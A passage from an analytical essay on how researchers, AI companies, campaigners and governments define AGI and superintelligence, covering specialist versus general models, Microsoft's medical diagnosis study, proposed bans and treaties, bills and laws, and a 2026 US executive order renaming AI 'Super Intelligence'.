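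The results in medicine are more mixed. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed instructions, scored 90.2% on a set of medical licensing questions, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained for medicine. The two models had different origins, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of specialising. Daniel Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. When each model saw three worked examples before answering, the medical version was significantly better in 12% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38%, with no clear difference in the other half.

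Google's MedGemma, released in 2025, benefited more from its medical training. The smallest version scored 64.4% on medical licensing questions, while the general Gemma model of the same size scored 50.7%. Google said that a larger MedGemma came within three points of DeepSeek's R1, a general model many times its size, at about a tenth of the running cost. A hospital with limited computing power might reasonably choose MedGemma even though R1 scored higher. Licensing questions test medical knowledge and are a poor guide to how well a model would treat patients.

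Training on one subject can also improve another. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning on six kinds of problem. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, when they trained on other subjects. They needed direct practice to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. We would expect this if the value of broad training depends on how much relevant knowledge a system already has.

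None of these studies trained a specialist and a generalist from scratch with the same data and computation. They suggest that specialising can improve a model of a given size, but often by less than switching to a larger or newer general model would. Predicting protein shapes favours specialists more, because it requires extreme precision and the relevant measurements are unlike anything in ordinary text.

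### Routing among specialists

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the computation a broad model needs. The model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each token. Mixtral, released by the French company Mistral in 2023, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers. At each layer, the router sends the token to the two experts with the highest scores, and their outputs are combined. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token.

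William Fedus and colleagues at Google (2022) found that models that route each input to specialised parts of the network could learn up to seven times as fast as ordinary models with the same computing resources. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore see routing as a sign that general systems work best when their parts specialise.

"Expert" is a misleading name, though. Mistral's researchers looked for experts in particular subjects and found no obvious ones. The router sent texts on biology and philosophy to much the same experts, and its choices seemed to depend more on features of the text, such as the indentation of code, than on its subject. The experts also learn together as parts of one network, so nobody could remove one and use it alone as a biology specialist.

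In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose training many small models, each superhuman in one field, on exercises generated from explicit maps of the field's concepts. A general-purpose model would divide each question among them. To evaluate a new drug, for example, it might send parts of the question to a biochemistry model and a legal model, which would then reconcile their answers. Running only the models needed for each question should save energy, and adding more specialist models could bring the collection close to the breadth of AGI.

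The proposal still needs a generalist, because the model that divides the questions must have enough knowledge of every field to send each question to the right specialist. If a drug's legal status depends on a detail of its chemistry and the dividing model lacks that information, it will never send the detail to the legal model. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected collections of expert programs to fail where one field depends on another in this way.

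Definitions based on performance, such as those of Morris and colleagues, would count a collection of specialist systems, including Drexler's services, as general if it handled enough tasks, however it worked internally. But if a person must choose the right specialist for every question, part of the generality belongs to that person. If the collection makes that choice itself and detects when it needs more than one specialist, the whole seems general.

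Routing also makes the case for specialists hard to test. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it specialises internally. If a general system did match the specialist, they could reply that it must have specialised internally. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify in advance what internal specialisation looks like, and judging by Mixtral, it may not follow subjects at all.

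### Having a skill or being able to acquire it

DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat a leading program at each. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Whether AlphaZero counts as a general learner of board games or as three specialists therefore depends on whether the judgment is based on what its method can learn or on what each network can do.

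Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI is easier to measure because testers can time how quickly a system learns instead of checking an endless list of skills. Testers would still have to choose which skills to time and whether to count time or experience. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training, much sooner than any person could have. But in that time it played millions of games on thousands of specialised processors, far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. This is why Chollet counts experience instead of time, and by that measure AlphaZero learned very slowly.

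DeepMind has moved from Go to proteins to olympiad mathematics, but its researchers designed the systems and chose the training data each time. An SAI would have to do this work itself. Astra did something similar on a small scale when it wrote its own route-finder for a maze game, but larger adaptations are harder. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, thinks today's models still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. He would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to the same report.

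A definition of superintelligence can cover both having skills and acquiring them by specifying how much preparation a system may have. A requirement to already have a skill allows no preparation. A looser requirement might allow a month, with a fixed budget and no help from engineers, before the system must outperform the best experts at a task that is new to it. The right amount of preparation depends on how soon people need the work done.

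## How companies, campaigners and governments define superintelligence

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) described "super-intelligence" as a term that "means whatever the speaker wants". Companies, campaigners and governments all use the term in public documents, but their definitions differ on which tasks a system must perform, whom it must outperform, by how much and within what limits.

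### Company definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not define superintelligence. Evans points out that such systems might not need human intelligence. Which work is valuable also changes over time. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms. Machines now do most of that work, but nobody thinks a driverless combine harvester is an AGI. A definition based on jobs therefore has to specify which year's jobs count.

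In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders used "superintelligence" for future systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. In December 2025, Altman suggested a different test on a podcast. A superintelligence would be better than any person, even one with AI to help, at being president of the United States, running a major company or leading a large laboratory.

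Altman's test becomes harder to pass as AI improves, because people will have better AI to help them. A system passes only when human help no longer adds anything. Chess has already reached that point, though a person working with a program could once beat a program playing alone. The test would be hard to run, since a country is unlikely to make a machine president to test its ability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. He was unusually specific about time and resources. The system could work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, act about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and be run as millions of copies. Together, those copies might count as what Bostrom calls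 a collective superintelligence, although Amodei measures each copy against an individual scientist.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. This time it described abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners. A system exactly as good as a Nobel Prize winner in each field would meet this description but not its earlier one.

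Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was now in sight. 444's *Zuckerberg* (2025), a Hungarian news report, pointed out that he did not explain exactly what he meant by the word. He was clearer on an earnings call the same day, when he defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", as quoted in Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Like Good's definition, this one allows no exceptions.

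The "personal" in Meta's "personal superintelligence" refers to who will have the technology, not how capable it is. Forrester's *Meta* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's aim of bringing it "to everyone". Zuckerberg said that other companies, by contrast, mostly wanted to automate all valuable work.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 for very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted systems that work on particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. Most other definitions of superintelligence require competence across a wide range of tasks, but Suleyman treats limited breadth as a way to keep the technology under control.

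### The study behind "medical superintelligence"

One of Suleyman's examples is "medical superintelligence", a phrase Microsoft had used in June 2025 to present a study by Harsha Nori and colleagues. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. A physician or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price. A language model with access to the full case record provides only the information requested, and generates a plausible result if a requested test is not in the record. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

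Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another watches the cost. Using OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at about $2,400 per case, and 85.5% in a more expensive setting. The researchers tested 21 physicians from the United States and Britain on the 56 most recent cases. The physicians diagnosed an average of 20% correctly and spent about $2,960 per case.

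The panel mainly saved money. Without it, o3 still diagnosed 78.6% of the cases, but it spent about $7,850 on each.

The physicians in Microsoft's study were all generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to specialists. They could not consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, whereas the specialists in the MYCIN evaluation could use any reference books. Even if such help had doubled the physicians' score, it would have been only half of MAI-DxO's. But the study didn't compare the system with the best doctors working as they normally do.

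It also didn't test ordinary practice. The journal chooses cases because they are unusual and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the results can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

Microsoft argued that an AI could combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth across all of medicine, which no physician does. This is the breadth argument applied within one field. Suleyman later described medical superintelligence as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, together with skill at planning and prediction in clinics. A system could meet that description without outperforming experts. In the Levels of AGI table, it would be narrow and two levels below Superhuman, so it would lack two of the usual requirements for superintelligence, breadth and a margin over the best people.

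### A call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

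| Term | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans | Any | None given |
| Superintelligence, Altman in 2025 | Leading a country, company or laboratory | Any person with AI's help | Any | None given |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winner | Any | Tasks lasting up to weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed |
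| Superintelligence, Meta | Intelligence "in every way" | Humans | Any | None given |
| Medical superintelligence, Microsoft | Diagnosis and clinical planning | Medical experts | At least equal | None given |
| Superintelligence, the Statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant | None given |

A ban that used the Statement's wording would not apply to Microsoft's medical system, which is narrow, or to System B, which is only average in each occupation. A company could therefore run millions of copies of System B and replace a large part of the workforce without breaking the ban, even though the Statement lists economic obsolescence among the concerns about superintelligence.

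The signatories want to stop the development of superintelligence, but nobody can test whether a system outperforms all humans until somebody has built it. A regulator would have to predict a system's abilities before training or use a measure available at that stage.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times that limit, so the treaty would prevent anyone from training another model like GPT-4, which almost nobody considers superintelligent. The draft's supporters could reply that a safe limit has to be well below the dangerous level. A limit on calculations is much easier to check than a comparison with all humans, but it doesn't measure the breadth or depth of a system's abilities, so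 it could prohibit a very large narrow system and allow a more efficient general one.

### Definitions in bills and laws

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, contains a definition of "artificial superintelligence". The system must meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
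2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It might be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

System A, which only diagnoses eye disease, fails the second condition. System B meets it because it matches practitioners in every occupation. It would probably also meet the first condition, since many occupations involve long projects with broad aims. It may meet the third, because it is an average programmer and machine-learning engineer and could plausibly alter its own program. Under this bill, a system of average competence at everything could count as an artificial superintelligence.

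The result depends on the words "match or exceed" and on who counts as the "human", which is unspecified. If a court took "human" to mean an untrained adult, a system much weaker than System B could satisfy the second condition. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that general intelligence had already arrived, might say that some models of early 2026 satisfied it. If "human" meant the best expert in each field, System B would not satisfy it.

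The bill requires developers to have a system evaluated if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is a simpler test than whether the system meets the definition of superintelligence. The definition matters for what the government's evaluators would look for.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates broad systems without using the word "superintelligence". It defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. System B would easily qualify, and would not need to outperform any human to do so. The Act places further duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Comparing models with each other avoids having to choose which humans to compare them with, but the standard rises whenever the leading models improve.

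### Official usage in the United States

In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump proposed that the United States replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

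Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text of the order, which requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They do not have to change earlier regulations or contracts. The newspaper describes the new wording as an attempt to improve AI's public image when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter controls on it.

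The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This includes spam filters and programs that recommend films, because a system does not have to exceed humans at anything. All four imaginary systems, including System A, would be super intelligence under the order.

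The White House used the new term to describe America.gov, a government website that Trump launched on the day he signed the order. The site answers questions about public services with the help of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

The definition is provisional. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The proposed definition must reflect the capabilities described at the start of the order, where AI systems help people achieve "what was previously impossible" in science, medicine and nearly every other domain.

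Good and Bostrom compared machines with people, whereas the order compares people who have the technology with people who don't. A microscope also lets people do what was previously impossible, though only in some domains. This kind of definition could include a system that never outperforms a good scientist but saves scientists a lot of time.

The order's current definition of "superintelligence" covers spam filters, so Congress would ban their development if it combined that definition with the prohibition the Statement calls for. Nobody has proposed this, but anyone who now uses the term in an American law will have to define it again.

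Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its main commitments, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, whether or not those models are superintelligent. Each company agrees to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and put a committee of its board in charge of oversight.

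*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. An auditor would need standards for what counts as a frontier model and as a working control, which the companies plan to develop together.

On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China's statement the next day called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names mean the same thing under the order's definition. Under Bostrom's definition, talks about superintelligence could leave out most of the systems the two countries already use, including those that cause security incidents.

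### Company earnings calls

Trump also pressed companies to adopt the term. On 8 October he posted that the White House regarded anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" as an enemy, according to the South Korean reporter 문 (2026) in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*. The response in the reports on the third quarter of 2026 was mixed.

| Company | Usage |
|---|---|
| Tesla | Elon Musk used both "AI" and "SI" on the call |
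| SpaceX | Replaced "AI" with "SI" in its quarterly report |
| Meta | Zuckerberg spoke of bringing personalised "SI" to everyone |
| IBM | The chief executive used "Super Intelligence" in the results statement |
| Microsoft | Kept "AI" in its results, but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders |
| Amazon and Alphabet | Kept "AI" |

Musk said on the Tesla call that the company's humanoid robot did not yet use any advanced "AI or SI". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that customers were using "Super Intelligence" to transform how they operate, while the finance chief told analysts how much of the consulting revenue came from AI. Both quotations are in Ekonomist's *IBM’den beklentilerin üzerinde çeyrek performansı* (2026), a Turkish report.

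SpaceX now has a business segment called Super Intelligence, which earned $7.6 billion in the quarter, more than the company's satellite internet service, Starlink. The segment rents out computing capacity and operates Grok, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. Its revenue would therefore include rent from a customer who used the computers to train a spam filter.

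Rebranding AI as "superintelligence" is not evidence that the products changed. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reasonably argues that people should expect evidence before they accept the new label. The label also makes Zuckerberg's statements harder to interpret. In 2025 he used "superintelligence" to mean a future system that would surpass people in every way, but a listener in 2026 could take "SI" to mean Meta's existing assistant.

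In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that the SEC gave no immediate details. The agency could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably require a formal process that includes a cost-benefit analysis. Companies might challenge such a rule in court as compelled speech.

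### Contracts that depend on AGI

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI under agreements that limited its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter would have made that moment very hard to identify, because "most economically valuable work" covers so much. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

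The test is easier to apply, but it doesn't measure breadth or depth. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so a narrow program extremely good at placing advertisements might pass. System B would fail if competition drove the price of its work to almost nothing.

Under new terms the two companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not define AGI. A panel that followed Morris and colleagues could accept System B, while one that followed Aguirre would require a system at the level of top experts, which might take years longer and cost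 OpenAI a great deal of money.

### How wording changes forecasts

A survey from late 2023 shows how much the wording of a question can affect expert forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues asked different groups among 2,778 AI researchers about two similar milestones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

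The forecasts put the two events 69 years apart. They should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks, and if machines can do every task, it is hard to see what work any occupation would leave for people. By comparison, the 50% date for the first event had moved only 13 years, from 2060, since a similar survey in 2022.

The researchers who ran the survey did not know what caused the gap. The question about occupations first asked people to consider particular jobs, which may have reminded them of practical difficulties. "Every task" may also have made them think of short, well-defined problems, while "every occupation" suggests years of responsibility for messy work.

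The survey predates models trained to reason at length, so it is too old to use for dates. But the 69-year gap is a reason to be careful with any headline that experts expect AGI or superintelligence by a certain year. Two such headlines can differ by decades because the experts were asked different questions, even when they agree about how fast AI is improving.
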